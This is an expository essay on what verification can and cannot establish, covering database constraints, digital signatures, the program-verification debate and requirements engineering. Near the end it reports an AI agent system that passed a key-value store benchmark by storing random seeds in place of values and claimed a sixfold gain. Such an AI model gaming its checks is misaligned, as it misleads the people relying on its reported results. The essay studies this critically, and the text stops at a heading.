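The rule catches the extra zero in Ben's salary. It misses the error in Carla's, where the clerk swapped two digits, because 25,000 is a possible salary. If Carla's pay grade runs from 45,000 to 60,000, a constraint that ties salaries to grades would reject 25,000, but it would still accept a wrong figure such as 55,000, and it would work only if somebody had entered her grade correctly. To check each salary exactly, the company would also have to store the contract figures, which somebody could have miscopied.

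The database rejects Dev's correct salary because somebody wrote the range rule before the company hired anyone with so high a salary. A clerk in a hurry might type 200,000 to get past the check, and the database would then contain a false figure because of its integrity rule. Date writes in the chapter *Constraints and Predicates* that an inconsistent state is certainly incorrect, because it cannot correspond to a true state of affairs. This holds only if the constraints themselves are true of the world.

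Even when a violation reveals an error, it may not show where the error is. Chomicki (2008), in *Database Consistency*, gives a table in which Gates of Redmond appears twice, with salaries of 20 million and 30 million, although the rule allows only one salary per name. If the rule is right, at least one of the rows must be wrong, but the table alone doesn't show which one, or whether both are.

Deleting every row would remove the conflict, because an empty table satisfies its constraints vacuously. Date complains in *Constraints and Predicates*, a 2001 tutorial on the BRCommunity website, that SQL accepts an empty table even under a `CHECK` requiring that the table not be empty, or that 1 = 0. But under the closed-world assumption, an empty table of employees still amounts to a claim that the company employs nobody.

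### Reiter on what a database knows

Chomicki's lecture takes the conventional view that constraints are "the properties of the world". Raymond Reiter argued in the abstract of a 1988 talk that they are statements about the contents of the database, or about what it "knows". He treated a database as a set of logical sentences, which can be incomplete. It might contain "Mary or Sue teaches Psychology 100" without anything that settles which one does. The answer to "does anyone teach Psychology 100?" is then yes, but the answer to "is there a known teacher of Psychology 100?" is no. Reiter wrote $K$ for "knows", following earlier work by Hector Levesque. Roughly, $K A$ holds if the stored sentences imply $A$.

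His main example is the rule that every employee has a social security number:

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{emp}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\; \text{ssn}(x,y)\big).$$

At the time, there were two definitions of when a database satisfies such a rule. The *consistency* definition requires that the stored sentences and the rule can all be true together. The *entailment* definition requires that the stored sentences imply the rule.

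Suppose the rule is that every employee has a number, and a database contains only the sentence "Mary is an employee". The database satisfies the rule under the consistency definition, because Mary could have a number that nobody has recorded. It violates the rule under the entailment definition, because the sentence doesn't imply that she has one. Reiter thought this database should fail, because the rule is meant to make somebody enter Mary's number. That favours entailment, but the entailment definition has trouble with an empty database. An empty database intuitively satisfies the rule because it lists no employees, but it doesn't imply that every employee has a number.

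Reiter's own version puts $K$ into the rule:

$$\forall x\,\big(K\,\text{emp}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\; K\,\text{ssn}(x,y)\big).$$

For every known employee there must now be a known number. The three definitions give these results:

| Stored sentences | Consistency | Entailment | Reiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| Mary is an employee | satisfied | violated | violated |
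| Mary is an employee; her number is 123 | satisfied | violated | satisfied |

Entailment fails even in the last row, because Mary's complete record does not rule out some other employee without a number. Adding the closed-world assumption would repair this and make the entailment definition agree with Reiter in all three cases, so the dispute hardly affects an ordinary payroll table. It matters once a database has deliberate gaps. Reiter could write $K\,\exists y\;\text{ssn}(x,y)$ instead of $\exists y\;K\,\text{ssn}(x,y)$, and the rule would then only require the database to record that Mary has some number, without specifying which.

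Some later systems do treat such rules as claims about the world, which surprises their users. *Description logics* are formal languages for stating facts about categories and relationships. According to *Integrating Description Logics and Relational Databases*, if somebody adds a person without a social security number, a system based on these logics infers that the person has an unknown number instead of reporting an error. *Bridging the Gap Between OWL and Relational Databases* describes the same problem with OWL, a description-logic language for the web. Users often expect some OWL axioms to check the data because they look like integrity constraints, but these axioms don't check it.

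Reiter's $K$ depends only on what the database contains, so a database can "know" a falsehood, which in ordinary English nobody can. If a clerk invents the number 123 for Mary, the database "knows" that her number is 123 and satisfies the constraint. If Mary has a number and the clerk forgets to enter it, the database violates the constraint even though the corresponding statement about the world is true. Reiter's analysis therefore fits Date's maxim well. It also explains, as the maxim does not, that the system can enforce the social security rule completely because the rule constrains only the contents of the database.

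People still choose constraints because of what they believe about the world. Demolombe and Jones, in *Integrity Constraints Revisited* (1996), refined Reiter's account to allow for this. They separated the database's description of the world, which may be wrong, from information that is guaranteed to be true and that the system uses to find errors in that description. Constraints then mark the parts of the database that must be valid or complete. In the salary example, the guaranteed information would be that nobody earns more than 200,000, so a salary of 480,000 would have to be an error. The guarantee has to come from outside the database, and Dev's contract shows that the company wasn't entitled to give it.

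### What a signature proves

Range rules cannot detect someone changing Asha's salary from 52,000 to 53,000, but cryptography can. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of bits (256 for SHA-256, a common choice), and changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. There are more possible files than strings, so some files must share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that share a SHA-256 hash. Researchers have found such pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. A matching SHA-256 hash is therefore very strong evidence that a file is the same as the one hashed earlier, provided nobody has replaced the hash too.

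A *digital signature* deals with replacement. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may use. Signing software computes a signature from the private key and the file's hash, and a verifier then checks

$$\text{Verify}(\text{public key},\ \text{file},\ \text{signature}) = \text{accept}.$$

If the signature scheme is secure and the private key has not leaked, a signature that passes verification shows that the holder of the key signed exactly these bytes. To connect the key with a name, the verifier needs a *certificate*, in which a certificate authority states, under its own signature, whose key it is. The certificate is only as reliable as the authority's checks. Neither the signature nor the certificate shows that the file's contents are true. Suppose Carla earns 52,000, but the payroll manager signs a record that gives her salary as 25,000. The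 signature is valid. If a colleague later corrects the figure without signing the record again, verification fails, although the record is now true.

The C2PA standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, uses signatures to record where images and other media came from. A camera or editing program attaches a *manifest*, a signed statement about the file's origin and history with a hash that ties it to the content. C2PA maintains a list of approved certificate authorities that all checking software must recognise, and it uses trusted time-stamps to establish when a signature was made. Viewers can conclude from a camera's signature that the camera captured the scene in the picture only if the camera signs nothing except images of scenes it captured.

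### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in August 2025, with firmware version 2.00. Nikon said it wanted to help people confirm that images are authentic and to protect the imaging industry from falsification. Photographers could request a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it onto the camera.

Adam Horshack, who owned two of these cameras, soon got one of them to sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how he set up signing on only one camera. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!", then moved the memory card to the signing camera. Its multiple-exposure mode can overlay a new exposure on a raw image from the card. According to Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service*, Horshack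 took the new exposure with the lens cap on, so it was black and left the first picture unchanged. The camera signed the combination, and the online verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, passed it as genuine. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* stresses that Horshack did not have to crack the camera's cryptography.

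This first demonstration seems less alarming given that no signature can show whether a camera captured a scene or a good enough picture of one. He could have pointed the signing camera at the same graphic, and it would have produced a validly signed image with the same words.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that in his second demonstration he used generative AI to make an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw format and grafted the data onto a file from his other camera. The multiple-exposure mode again produced a valid signature. This time no camera had photographed the picture, so it would contain no reflections or screen pixels to reveal the forgery.

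The online tool was arguably right about everything it checked. The bytes had not changed since signing, and the key belonged to a certified Nikon camera. For the tool, the failure was a model gap, because the assumption that such a camera signs only its own captures was false. For Nikon, the classification depends on the firmware's written requirements. If they limited signing to what the sensor had captured, the firmware violated them and Nikon's testing missed the violation, which is an evaluation gap. If nobody had thought about overlays, it was a requirement gap. In its notice of 5 September, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), Nikon said only that it had confirmed an issue and suspended the service.

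Nikon later confirmed that it would revoke every C2PA certificate issued so far, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revocation withdraws support from genuine photographs as well as falsified ones. It also works only if the verification software acts on it, and heise online's *Photo news* reports that other verification sites went on accepting the falsified images. The design of the standard may be part of the reason. C2PA lets software record a certificate's status at the time of signing, and its guidance for version 2.0 says that manifests can be validated indefinitely, even if the signing credentials later expire or are revoked. This is sensible when a photographer's certificate expires, but it could also keep Horshack's images valid, because their certificates were good when the camera signed them.

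## The philosophical dispute over program verification

From the late 1970s, computer scientists and philosophers argued, often angrily, about whether a mathematical proof can show that a program works. Some critics held that nobody would ever have good reason to believe such a proof. Others held that even a believable proof cannot guarantee what happens when the program runs in the physical world. Digital signatures have a similar limit, since a valid signature does not make a photograph genuine, but hardly anyone faults the mathematics of signatures for that.

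### How people come to believe a proof

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Someone with a new proof explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to a journal. If the result interests people, they restate it in their own terms, generalize it, find other proofs and use it in their own work, and their confidence in it grows. Publication alone is weak evidence that a proof is correct. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it.

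Their main argument runs as follows:

1. A proof makes people confident of a theorem only after a community has read it, reworked it and used it.
2. No community will do this for the proof of a real program, because such proofs are long, dull and unconnected with one another.
3. Proofs of programs therefore cannot make anyone more confident that a program works.

De Millo and colleagues were probably right that people wouldn't read formal proofs of programs. They imagined a programmer who gives an automatic verifier 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof, which nobody would try to explain to a friend. In *Fetzer*, a post to the system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) agrees that such proofs are impenetrable but doesn't think this is much to worry about. Mathematicians need to read one another's proofs because people make mistakes, but a proof checker can check the steps of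 a formal proof without anyone reading them.

De Millo and colleagues had considered this answer and wrote that, without some real-world basis, trust in an automatic verifier would be blind faith. But trust in a proof checker can have much the same basis as trust in a theorem. People can read its code (the kernel of HOL Light is 200 lines), try it on many unrelated proofs, and report what goes wrong. De Millo and colleagues recommended general-purpose software whose reliability grows as more people examine and reuse it, and a proof checker fits that description well.

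One of their own examples counts against relying on readers to find errors. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's work. A third group then produced a proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. Two of the three groups now agreed, but nobody had found the error. A proof checker would have stopped at a faulty step, although translating such proofs into a formal language would have been impractical at the time.

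De Millo and colleagues also predicted that a verifier would never output "VERIFIED" for any real program of sufficient size. In 1979 they could point out that nobody had yet verified a working system. Paulson, in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), describes seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's resources) whose developers have verified all its functions. Because the prediction said "never", this one system is enough to refute it. Paulson also mentions researchers who tested CompCert, a largely verified compiler, and found bugs in its unverified parts. He concludes that people do not seem to discover bugs in verified code, though this is a broad conclusion to draw from a few intensively studied systems.

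A kernel is still very different from the billing and ticketing systems that De Millo and colleagues had in mind. They mention the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for going uphill and downhill. The specification of such a system can be about as long as its code and may change daily. Verifying seL4 does not show that it would be practical to verify the payroll and keep the proof up to date.

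Some of their other objections don't concern readers, and these have lasted better. One is that requirements start out informal while the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must itself be informal. Another is that a proof is valuable only if the programmer derived the specification and the program independently. Suppose a sorting routine drops duplicates and therefore fails its proof. The programmer could repair the routine, or she could weaken the specification so that each value need appear only once in the output. Either change would give her a valid proof, but the second fits the specification to the mistake. De Millo and colleagues thought that revising both texts during design was unavoidable, but that agreement between the two then provides less evidence that either is right.

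They also worried that designers who believe a program cannot fail might not prepare for errors. The developers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, made no special provision for handling errors during execution, because they expected every program to have a proof. If a proved program then meets conditions outside its specification, nothing limits the damage.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who wrote to the journal about the paper in 1979, says on the web page for his *Letter to the Editor* that the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. He thinks it contrasted sensible engineers who ignored verification with the most naive enthusiasts for it, though he admits that there were quite a few of these enthusiasts. De Millo and Lipton had not changed their minds by 2021. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program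 Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) reports that the event was hardly a debate, because both men and the moderator agreed that the paper had stood the test of time.

### Smith on models and the world

The informal step from wishes to requirements is also central to Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, asked whether people could sleep more easily if somebody proved the programs in missile systems correct. He thought not, and his argument has five steps:

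1. Designers write both the specification and the program in terms of a model of the world.
2. Every model leaves things out, because nobody could think or compute with a complete one.
3. A proof establishes that the program agrees with the specification. It does not address whether the model fits the world.
4. A computer that lands a plane or administers a drug acts on the world itself.
5. A proof therefore cannot assure anyone that the system will do what people intend.

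Smith wanted computer scientists to call the result of a proof that a program meets its specification "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". If a proof attempt fails, the program and the specification disagree, but the error may be in the specification.

His first example is a program that factors a number $C$, with the specification that it return $A$ and $B$ such that $A \times B = C$. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. The programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, and the program returns −1 and −14. One could then require both factors to be greater than 1, but no program can meet that specification for 13, which has no such factors. The specification therefore needs another clause for prime numbers.

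All of that is a requirement gap, and it occurs in pure arithmetic. In his second example, which involves physical objects, a company orders refrigerators that must keep their contents between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts, and have a volume of half a cubic metre. The buyer does not think to write that a refrigerator must not weigh a ton or throw objects across the kitchen. The contract is also too strict, because a good refrigerator will break the temperature rule if somebody unplugs it or runs a toaster inside it. A human supplier fills in such things from common sense, which a program cannot rely on.

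Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because the simulated world is a model too. Smith thought the main evidence had to come from using a system for a long time in its actual setting, with room for it to fail, and that a proof was added insurance at best. He still thought writing proofs was useful, because it forces people to spell out their model and often exposes bugs. Nobody can test missile systems in a real war, so he suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

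Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, argues against the claim that designers always work from a model. He distinguishes a facsimile, such as a one-tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel, from an abstraction, such as the number of oranges in a bowl. The small aircraft is a separate object that may differ from the real one in ways that matter. The number of oranges is a fact about the bowl itself. Stating it leaves out other facts, but that need not make the statement less accurate. Ladkin's example is that "my jacket is red" is no less true for omitting the jacket's size. A program that calculates greatest common divisors has mathematics itself as its subject, so its specification needs no facsimile.

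Ladkin also borrows an argument from George Berkeley. On a common reading, John Locke held that people perceive only ideas of objects. Berkeley asked how they could then know that an idea resembles its object. Ladkin puts the same question to Smith. If designers knew the world only through their models, they could never tell whether a model resembles it. If they can compare the two, they have some direct access to the world, and in some cases they could describe it directly in the specification.

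Ladkin refutes the universal claim, though Smith had already partly conceded the case of mathematics by calling the relation between model and world there "relatively unproblematic". The Berkeley argument establishes less. It shows that people can compare a model with the world, but that comparison is not part of the proof, and people who can see part of the world may miss the part that matters.

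The red jacket example also leaves out what usually goes wrong. Smith mentions traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by their metal and miss bicycles. A description of traffic that didn't mention bicycles would be incomplete but true. The controller does something riskier by treating "no metal" as "nobody waiting", which is false whenever a cyclist is there. Programs often have to act as if nothing else is relevant, which can turn an omission into an error.

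Ladkin agrees with Smith about the systems that worried Smith. He accepts that nobody can precisely establish whether the requirements for a drug dispenser or a missile warning system match what their users intend, and he calls requirements the logical weak point. In 1960, for example, an American early-warning system reported the rising moon as a missile attack.

### Fetzer on physical machines

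James Fetzer, a philosopher, thought that De Millo and colleagues had the right conclusion and the wrong reasons. In his view they had confused formal proofs with the proof sketches that mathematicians publish. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued instead that verifying programs was impossible in principle. His argument can be put in four steps:

1. A program that runs is part of a physical machine and causes things to happen in it.
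2. People can know what a physical machine will do only from experience, and such knowledge is always uncertain.
3. A deductive proof gives certainty only about abstract objects, such as algorithms.
4. No proof can therefore guarantee what a running program will do.

Ten prominent verification researchers responded in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer's article misrepresented their goals, because verification did not aim at an absolute guarantee. This slightly oversimplified the field's position. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), quotes Hoare's earlier statement that one can in principle discover "all the consequences of executing" a program from its text by pure deduction. Taken literally, that is the claim Fetzer denied. Barwise, a logician, observed that Fetzer's more thoughtful critics backed away from Hoare's claim by defending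 verification as a science that makes accurate predictions.

Readers have attributed several claims to Fetzer, and refuting one may not refute the others. The most sweeping is that nobody can prove anything about a program running on real hardware. Ladkin refutes this with the specification "P or not P", which every running program meets, even if the hardware fails.

Ladkin's counterexample is valid, but only because its specification forbids nothing. Let $B$ be the set of everything the machine could logically do, and let a specification $S$ permit some part of $B$. Logic alone can guarantee that the machine meets $S$ only if $S$ permits all of $B$. If $S$ forbids even one behaviour in $B$, ruling that behaviour out requires evidence about the machine. So Fetzer can retreat to a narrower claim that Ladkin's example does not refute, namely that no proof by itself guarantees any behaviour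 that the machine could logically have failed to show.

In his reply to Smith, Ladkin has a device that comes closer to real software. Let $P$ be the result that people want, and let $H$ mean that the hardware, with the right program loaded, works exactly as its designers defined. A proof cannot establish $P$, but it can establish

$$\text{not } H \text{ or } P,$$

which is the same as "if $H$, then $P$". This is informative, because if $P$ fails, the owner should call a hardware engineer and leave the programmers alone. It also makes clear how the proof and the evidence combine. Since $P$ holds whenever $H$ does,

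$$\Pr(P) \ge \Pr(H).$$

If tests indicate that the hardware will work as defined throughout a flight with probability 0.99999, then $P$ is at least that probable. The proof establishes the inequality, but the figure of 0.99999 has to come from experience, as Fetzer insisted.

One could also object that Fetzer's argument refutes itself. He used reasoning alone to reach a conclusion about what people can establish about physical computers. If deduction can establish nothing about physical things, it cannot establish that conclusion either. The objection is fair against this sweeping claim, but it fails against the narrower claim that deduction cannot make us certain how a particular machine will behave. Fetzer drew a conclusion about the limits of deduction, which did not require him to deduce any machine's behavior.

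A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that Fetzer allowed certainty about algorithms even though people check proofs about them with brains, paper and computers, which are also physical and can also fail. If physical failure rules out certainty about programs, it also rules out certainty that anyone has correctly checked a long proof in pure mathematics. The two cases still differ, since a fault in the checker affects only whether people know the theorem, whereas a fault in the computer can make a prediction about the program's behavior false. But in practice, the contrast between certain mathematics and uncertain computing is less sharp than Fetzer claimed.

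### Program and code

Hähnle's *Program and Code* (2022) rejects another claim, that nobody can verify a program even as a text with a defined meaning. He uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a machine. He grants that the behaviour of code depends on endless physical details, down to radiation and quantum effects, but mathematicians can prove things about a program just as they can about any other mathematical object. Fetzer's fallacy, he argues, was to conclude from the fact that code cannot be verified that programs cannot be either.

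This refutes the claim about texts, but Fetzer probably did not hold it. He accepted proofs about algorithms as logical structures and used "program" for something that causes events in a machine, which Hähnle calls code. Barwise notes that Fetzer was explicit about this. Fetzer and Hähnle use "program" for different things but largely agree about what can be proved. They disagree mainly about how much the difference between program text and running code matters. Hähnle thinks it matters little, because the software that turns one into the other introduces very few errors, and hardware has error correction wherever it is critical.

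Hähnle also shows that a program's text alone does not settle what it means. His example is a short Java procedure that prints a whole number and returns the next one. Java's whole numbers wrap round as Go's do, so the largest possible input gives a negative result. Many verification tools have an option to treat the numbers as unlimited, which is strictly wrong but reasonable if large inputs never occur. The print statement is harder to deal with, because describing its effect fully would require knowing what device is attached and how it works. Somebody has to decide which of these things count, and Hähnle calls the result the application context. He concedes that without one, a program merges into code "and Fetzer's criticism applies".

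### Verification as applied mathematics

The dispute has continued mainly because of a practical objection, that proofs are not worth the effort because they cannot guarantee what a machine will do. Paulson responds by comparing proofs about programs to Newton's derivation of the planets' motions from his laws. Nobody can prove that the planets will obey those laws tomorrow, but engineers use them because they are accurate enough to land people on the moon. A proof about a program likewise describes a simplified machine, and programmers know that real machines can overheat. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. He prefers the criticism of his colleague Avra Cohn, who had worked on the VIPER microprocessor and objected in 1989 to exaggerated accounts of what people had verified.

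Gerwin Klein, one of the developers of seL4, told Paulson that they still test code that the proof assumes is correct, kernel configurations that the proof doesn't cover, and the kernel's speed. They even test verified code, to find out whether it does what they expected when they wrote the specification.

The comparison with physics has a weakness. Barwise explains that conclusions drawn from approximately true axioms will also be approximately true, provided the world is "continuous enough". If Newton's laws are slightly off, the predicted position of a planet is slightly off, but one wrong bit can make a whole program fail. De Millo and colleagues had used this fact against verification, arguing that if any small change can wreck a program, a proof of the old version provides no assurance about the new one. Paulson uses it against testing. He writes that a driver can learn a lot about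 a car from a short trip, but a computer is like a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Both are right, which counts against relying on either method alone.

Unlike planets, though, computers are designed to fit the model. Barwise considers the models behind program proofs better than average for applied mathematics, since engineers know quite well how a program produces its effects in a machine. He does warn against the Fallacy of Identification, his term for forgetting that a model is different from the thing it models. He says mathematicians commit it usefully while looking for a proof but have to stop once they have found one.

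In a later online exchange, Fetzer objected that he had consistently accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and he cited two pages of the 1988 article. If so, he ultimately defended the claim that a proof supports a prediction about a machine only together with fallible evidence about that machine. None of the replies refutes this claim, and most of his critics make it themselves.

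### Models of natural systems

Hähnle remarks that engineers have the blueprint of a computer, whereas scientists have no blueprint of nature. In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued from that difference, in the *Science* article *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. They took "verify" to mean "establish as true", which they thought possible only in a closed system such as logic. Natural systems are open. The modeller of an aquifer, for example, measures rock and water at a few boreholes and has to guess the rest.

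Successful predictions do not close the system. Arguing that a model is true because the wells stand at the levels it predicted is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since a false model could have predicted the same levels. In a basic model of steady groundwater flow, for example, the height of the water table depends on the ratio between how fast rain soaks in and how easily water moves through the rock. If a modeller doubles both numbers, the calculated heights stay the same but the water moves twice as fast. So a model can match every well and still be wrong by a factor of two about when a pollutant will arrive.

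Oreskes and her coauthors accepted that matching observations *confirm* a model, and that more numerous and varied matches confirm it better. But confirmation is always partial, and they thought models were mainly useful for guiding further study and challenging existing ideas. They granted that a modeller can check whether a computer solves a model's equations accurately, but this check doesn't show whether the equations describe the aquifer being modelled.

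Modellers replied that by "validated" they had never meant "true". Edward Rykiel, an ecologist, argued in *Testing Ecological Models* (1996) that validating a model means showing that it performs well enough for a stated purpose, context and set of criteria. A model that predicts water levels to within half a metre may be good enough for siting a well, even if it gets other things wrong. This defence of the practice is sound, and it makes validation another check against a written specification. It does not answer Oreskes and her coauthors where the stated purpose is a forecast that nobody can test in time, such as how water will move around buried nuclear waste over thousands of years. Someone who reads that such a model is "validated" may well think the word covers the forecast.

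### "Verified against S"

Much of the quarrel disappears if everyone writes "verified against $S$" instead of "verified", with the assumptions about the machine included in $S$. Smith, Fetzer, Ladkin, Barwise, Hähnle and Paulson could then all accept that a proof can establish that a program text meets $S$, that somebody has to determine by other means whether $S$ expresses what people want, and that only experience can show whether a given machine behaves as assumed. Edsger Dijkstra treated the first two as separate problems. De Millo and colleagues could also accept all three claims as a matter of logic, although they doubted that anyone would have grounds to believe a long proof.

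Smith and Ladkin would still disagree about terminology. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call such proofs proofs of correctness, because the public would take the phrase as a promise about the world. Ladkin regards the meaning of "verification" as a topic for committee meetings, and holds that everyone in the field already knows that a proof does not guarantee what people intended. That knowledge may not help the public, though, and surveys would be needed to find out whether readers do misunderstand.

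Ladkin and Smith also disagree about how often anyone can be sure that $S$ is right. Ladkin thinks this is sometimes possible, mainly for mathematical tasks, and wants to know how far such cases extend. Smith expected there always to be "another moon-rise", a situation that $S$ fails to anticipate.

The last disagreement is about whether proofs are worth the effort, which philosophy cannot settle. One letter to De Millo and colleagues, printed in *Letter to the Editor* (1979), came from someone with ten years' experience of statistical and econometric software who could not recall a single case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful. The writer divided errors into bugs in programs and mistakes in specifications. This is one person's memory of one kind of work, and the developers of seL4 evidently judged differently. How much a proof is worth depends on how many failures come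 from each kind of error, which varies by system.

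## Arguments that connect a specification to the world

In 1989 Dijkstra proposed that a formal specification should act as a "firewall" between programming errors and specification errors. It would separate the *correctness problem*, how to design a program that meets the specification, from the *pleasantness problem*, whether people would like a program that meets it. He wanted programmers to solve the first by manipulating symbols, and he recommended psychology and experiment for the second.

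In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, the software engineer Michael Jackson quotes this proposal and rejects it. He begins with a purely mathematical task, printing the first thousand prime numbers. A programmer who has never heard of prime numbers cannot do this, so Jackson concludes that the specification relies on knowledge from beyond the firewall. This argument seems weak because it concerns what the programmer has to know. The specification could include a definition of "prime number", and a proof checker could then check the program's proof with no other information.

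Jackson has a stronger argument about software that controls physical things. Two parts of such a system can affect each other through the physical world even if they share no data. Suppose one program in a greenhouse must run the heater whenever the air is below 20 degrees, and another must open the roof whenever the air is above 18. On a cold day the air may settle at 19 degrees, with the heater running and the roof open. Both programs meet their specifications, but the owner pays for heat that escapes through the roof. Jackson concludes that nobody can write an intelligible formal specification that cleanly separates such software from its surroundings. In his view the engineer's real product is behaviour in the world, so people should judge a radiotherapy system by whether patients receive the right dose in the right place.

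A designer who writes down how the greenhouse air responds to the heater and the roof can predict the conflict from the two specifications, so "nobody can" is too strong, at least for the greenhouse. The firewall causes trouble when nobody writes that description, because each side assumes it is the other's job.

### Assumptions about a turnstile

Jackson had already helped to develop a way of writing such things down. Krentsel and colleagues cite his 1997 paper with Pamela Zave, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, among the sources of a scheme that separates three statements. The requirement $R$ describes what should be true in the world. The specification $S$ describes what the machine does, in terms of things it can sense and control. The domain assumptions $W$ describe how the rest of the world behaves. The designer then has to show that

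$$W, S \vdash R,$$

which means that $R$ follows logically from $W$ and $S$ together.

For example, a coin-operated turnstile at a park entrance must let nobody in free, so entries must never outnumber payments. The machine can only receive a signal from the coin slot and lock or unlock the barrier, and it cannot detect people or money.

- $S$: for each coin signal, the machine unlocks the barrier for one rotation and then locks it again.
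- $W_1$: nobody gets in without turning the barrier, and each rotation admits at most one person.
- $W_2$: a locked barrier does not turn.
- $W_3$: each coin signal comes from a separate, genuine payment.

$W_1$ limits entries to the number of rotations. $S$ and $W_2$ limit rotations to the number of coin signals, and $W_3$ limits coin signals to the number of payments:

$$\text{entries} \le \text{rotations} \le \text{coin signals} \le \text{payments}.$$

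One Saturday, 200 people pay and the machine registers 200 coin signals and 200 rotations, but 207 people enter because seven teenagers jump over the barrier. The machine has done exactly what $S$ says, and the proof is still valid, since it only establishes that $R$ holds if $W$ and $S$ do. The teenagers got in without paying because $W_1$ was false.

Better software would not help, because the machine has no sensor for people who jump. The park could make $W_1$ true by installing a turnstile that reaches the ceiling. Engineers can often change the world to fit their assumptions, whereas an astronomer cannot alter the planets to fit a theory. But engineers usually can't restrict a product to the conditions that suit it. Jackson's example is the early pendulum clock, which ran faster in winter and slower in summer. Nobody would have accepted a clock for one season only, so clockmakers needed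 a pendulum that compensates for temperature.

A valid derivation can also be worthless. If the designer writes "visitors always pay" into $W$, then $R$ follows without any machine. $R$ itself may also be a poor record of what the park wants. A barrier welded shut satisfies it, because nobody can enter. The scheme is useful because it gives people a short list of statements, which they must still check against the park and its visitors.

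### The store that kept only seeds

The environment model $M$ in Krentsel and colleagues' formula $E(P, R, M) = \text{pass}$ has the same role as Zave and Jackson's $W$. Their main example is the key-value store that regenerated its values instead of storing them. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) first described it in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*. They had built Jitskit, a group of AI agents that design, write and test a store for one particular workload. After about twelve rounds without progress, Jitskit reported the sixfold gain in throughput. A surprised human reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values. The agent had stored only a 16-byte seed for each key, and its program passed every check.

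The seeds can take up much less space than the values. The paper's example specification has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 gigabytes, and a memory budget of 8 gigabytes. The seeds would take up 4 gigabytes.

Krentsel and colleagues blame both the requirements and the predictable benchmark, but the requirements may not be at fault. The example specification already requires a read to return whatever value the last write supplied. If the run in question had the same rule, the agent's program would violate it as soon as a client stored a value the generator could not produce. The fault would then lie in the environment model if it excluded such values, or in the tests if it allowed them.

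Changing the benchmark would also have led to this program's rejection. A 100-byte value can take $2^{800}$ forms, but a 16-byte seed can take only $2^{128}$, so if the values are random, no program can recover them all from 16-byte records. Liu and colleagues recommend hidden randomness of this kind, together with tests that restart the store.

Their experiments include a clearer requirement gap. A specification gave a memory budget of 8 gigabytes, and the first workable store used 8.0 gigabytes while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds. The person who wrote the specification had assumed any reasonable design would leave some room. Once the specification had a field for headroom, the agent left about 15 percent free.

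In a third run, the keys happened to be closely packed whole numbers, and the agent used each key directly as a position in a table. This was very fast, but it would return wrong results for most other sets of keys. Liu and colleagues count it as a hack, but add that if the real deployment has such keys, the specification should say so, which would make the shortcut legitimate.

### Why the gaps stay open

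Each of these repairs came after somebody noticed a fault. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can in general certify that no such faults remain.

Certifying that the requirement gap is closed would require showing that the requirements permit exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept. People often find it easier to judge a particular case than to state the rule behind their judgment, and they may form a view only when the case comes up. For example, a manager might not realise that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent has processed a four-figure one. Two programs trained on past decisions to predict people's judgments can match all of those decisions and still make different predictions about the next one.

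Certifying that the model gap is closed would require showing that the model omits nothing that matters. Reasoning within the model cannot show this, because the claim is about what lies outside it, and a more detailed model would need the same proof. Engineers can instead test the program in the real world, but some conditions are too dangerous or expensive to test, and others have not arisen yet. Releasing the program may even create new conditions by changing how people behave.

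Krentsel and colleagues allow one exception, the 8-bit adder. It qualifies because the property being verified is mathematical and leaves out physical conditions such as heat. The adder is also small enough for a computer to check every pair of inputs, but the exception doesn't depend on that. A 64-bit adder has $2^{128}$ pairs, which would take about $10^{22}$ years to check at a billion per second, so it needs a proof instead, yet its requirement and model are just as exact. The exception therefore covers much the same kind of case as Ladkin's program for greatest common divisors.

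### Is this more than ordinary fallibility?

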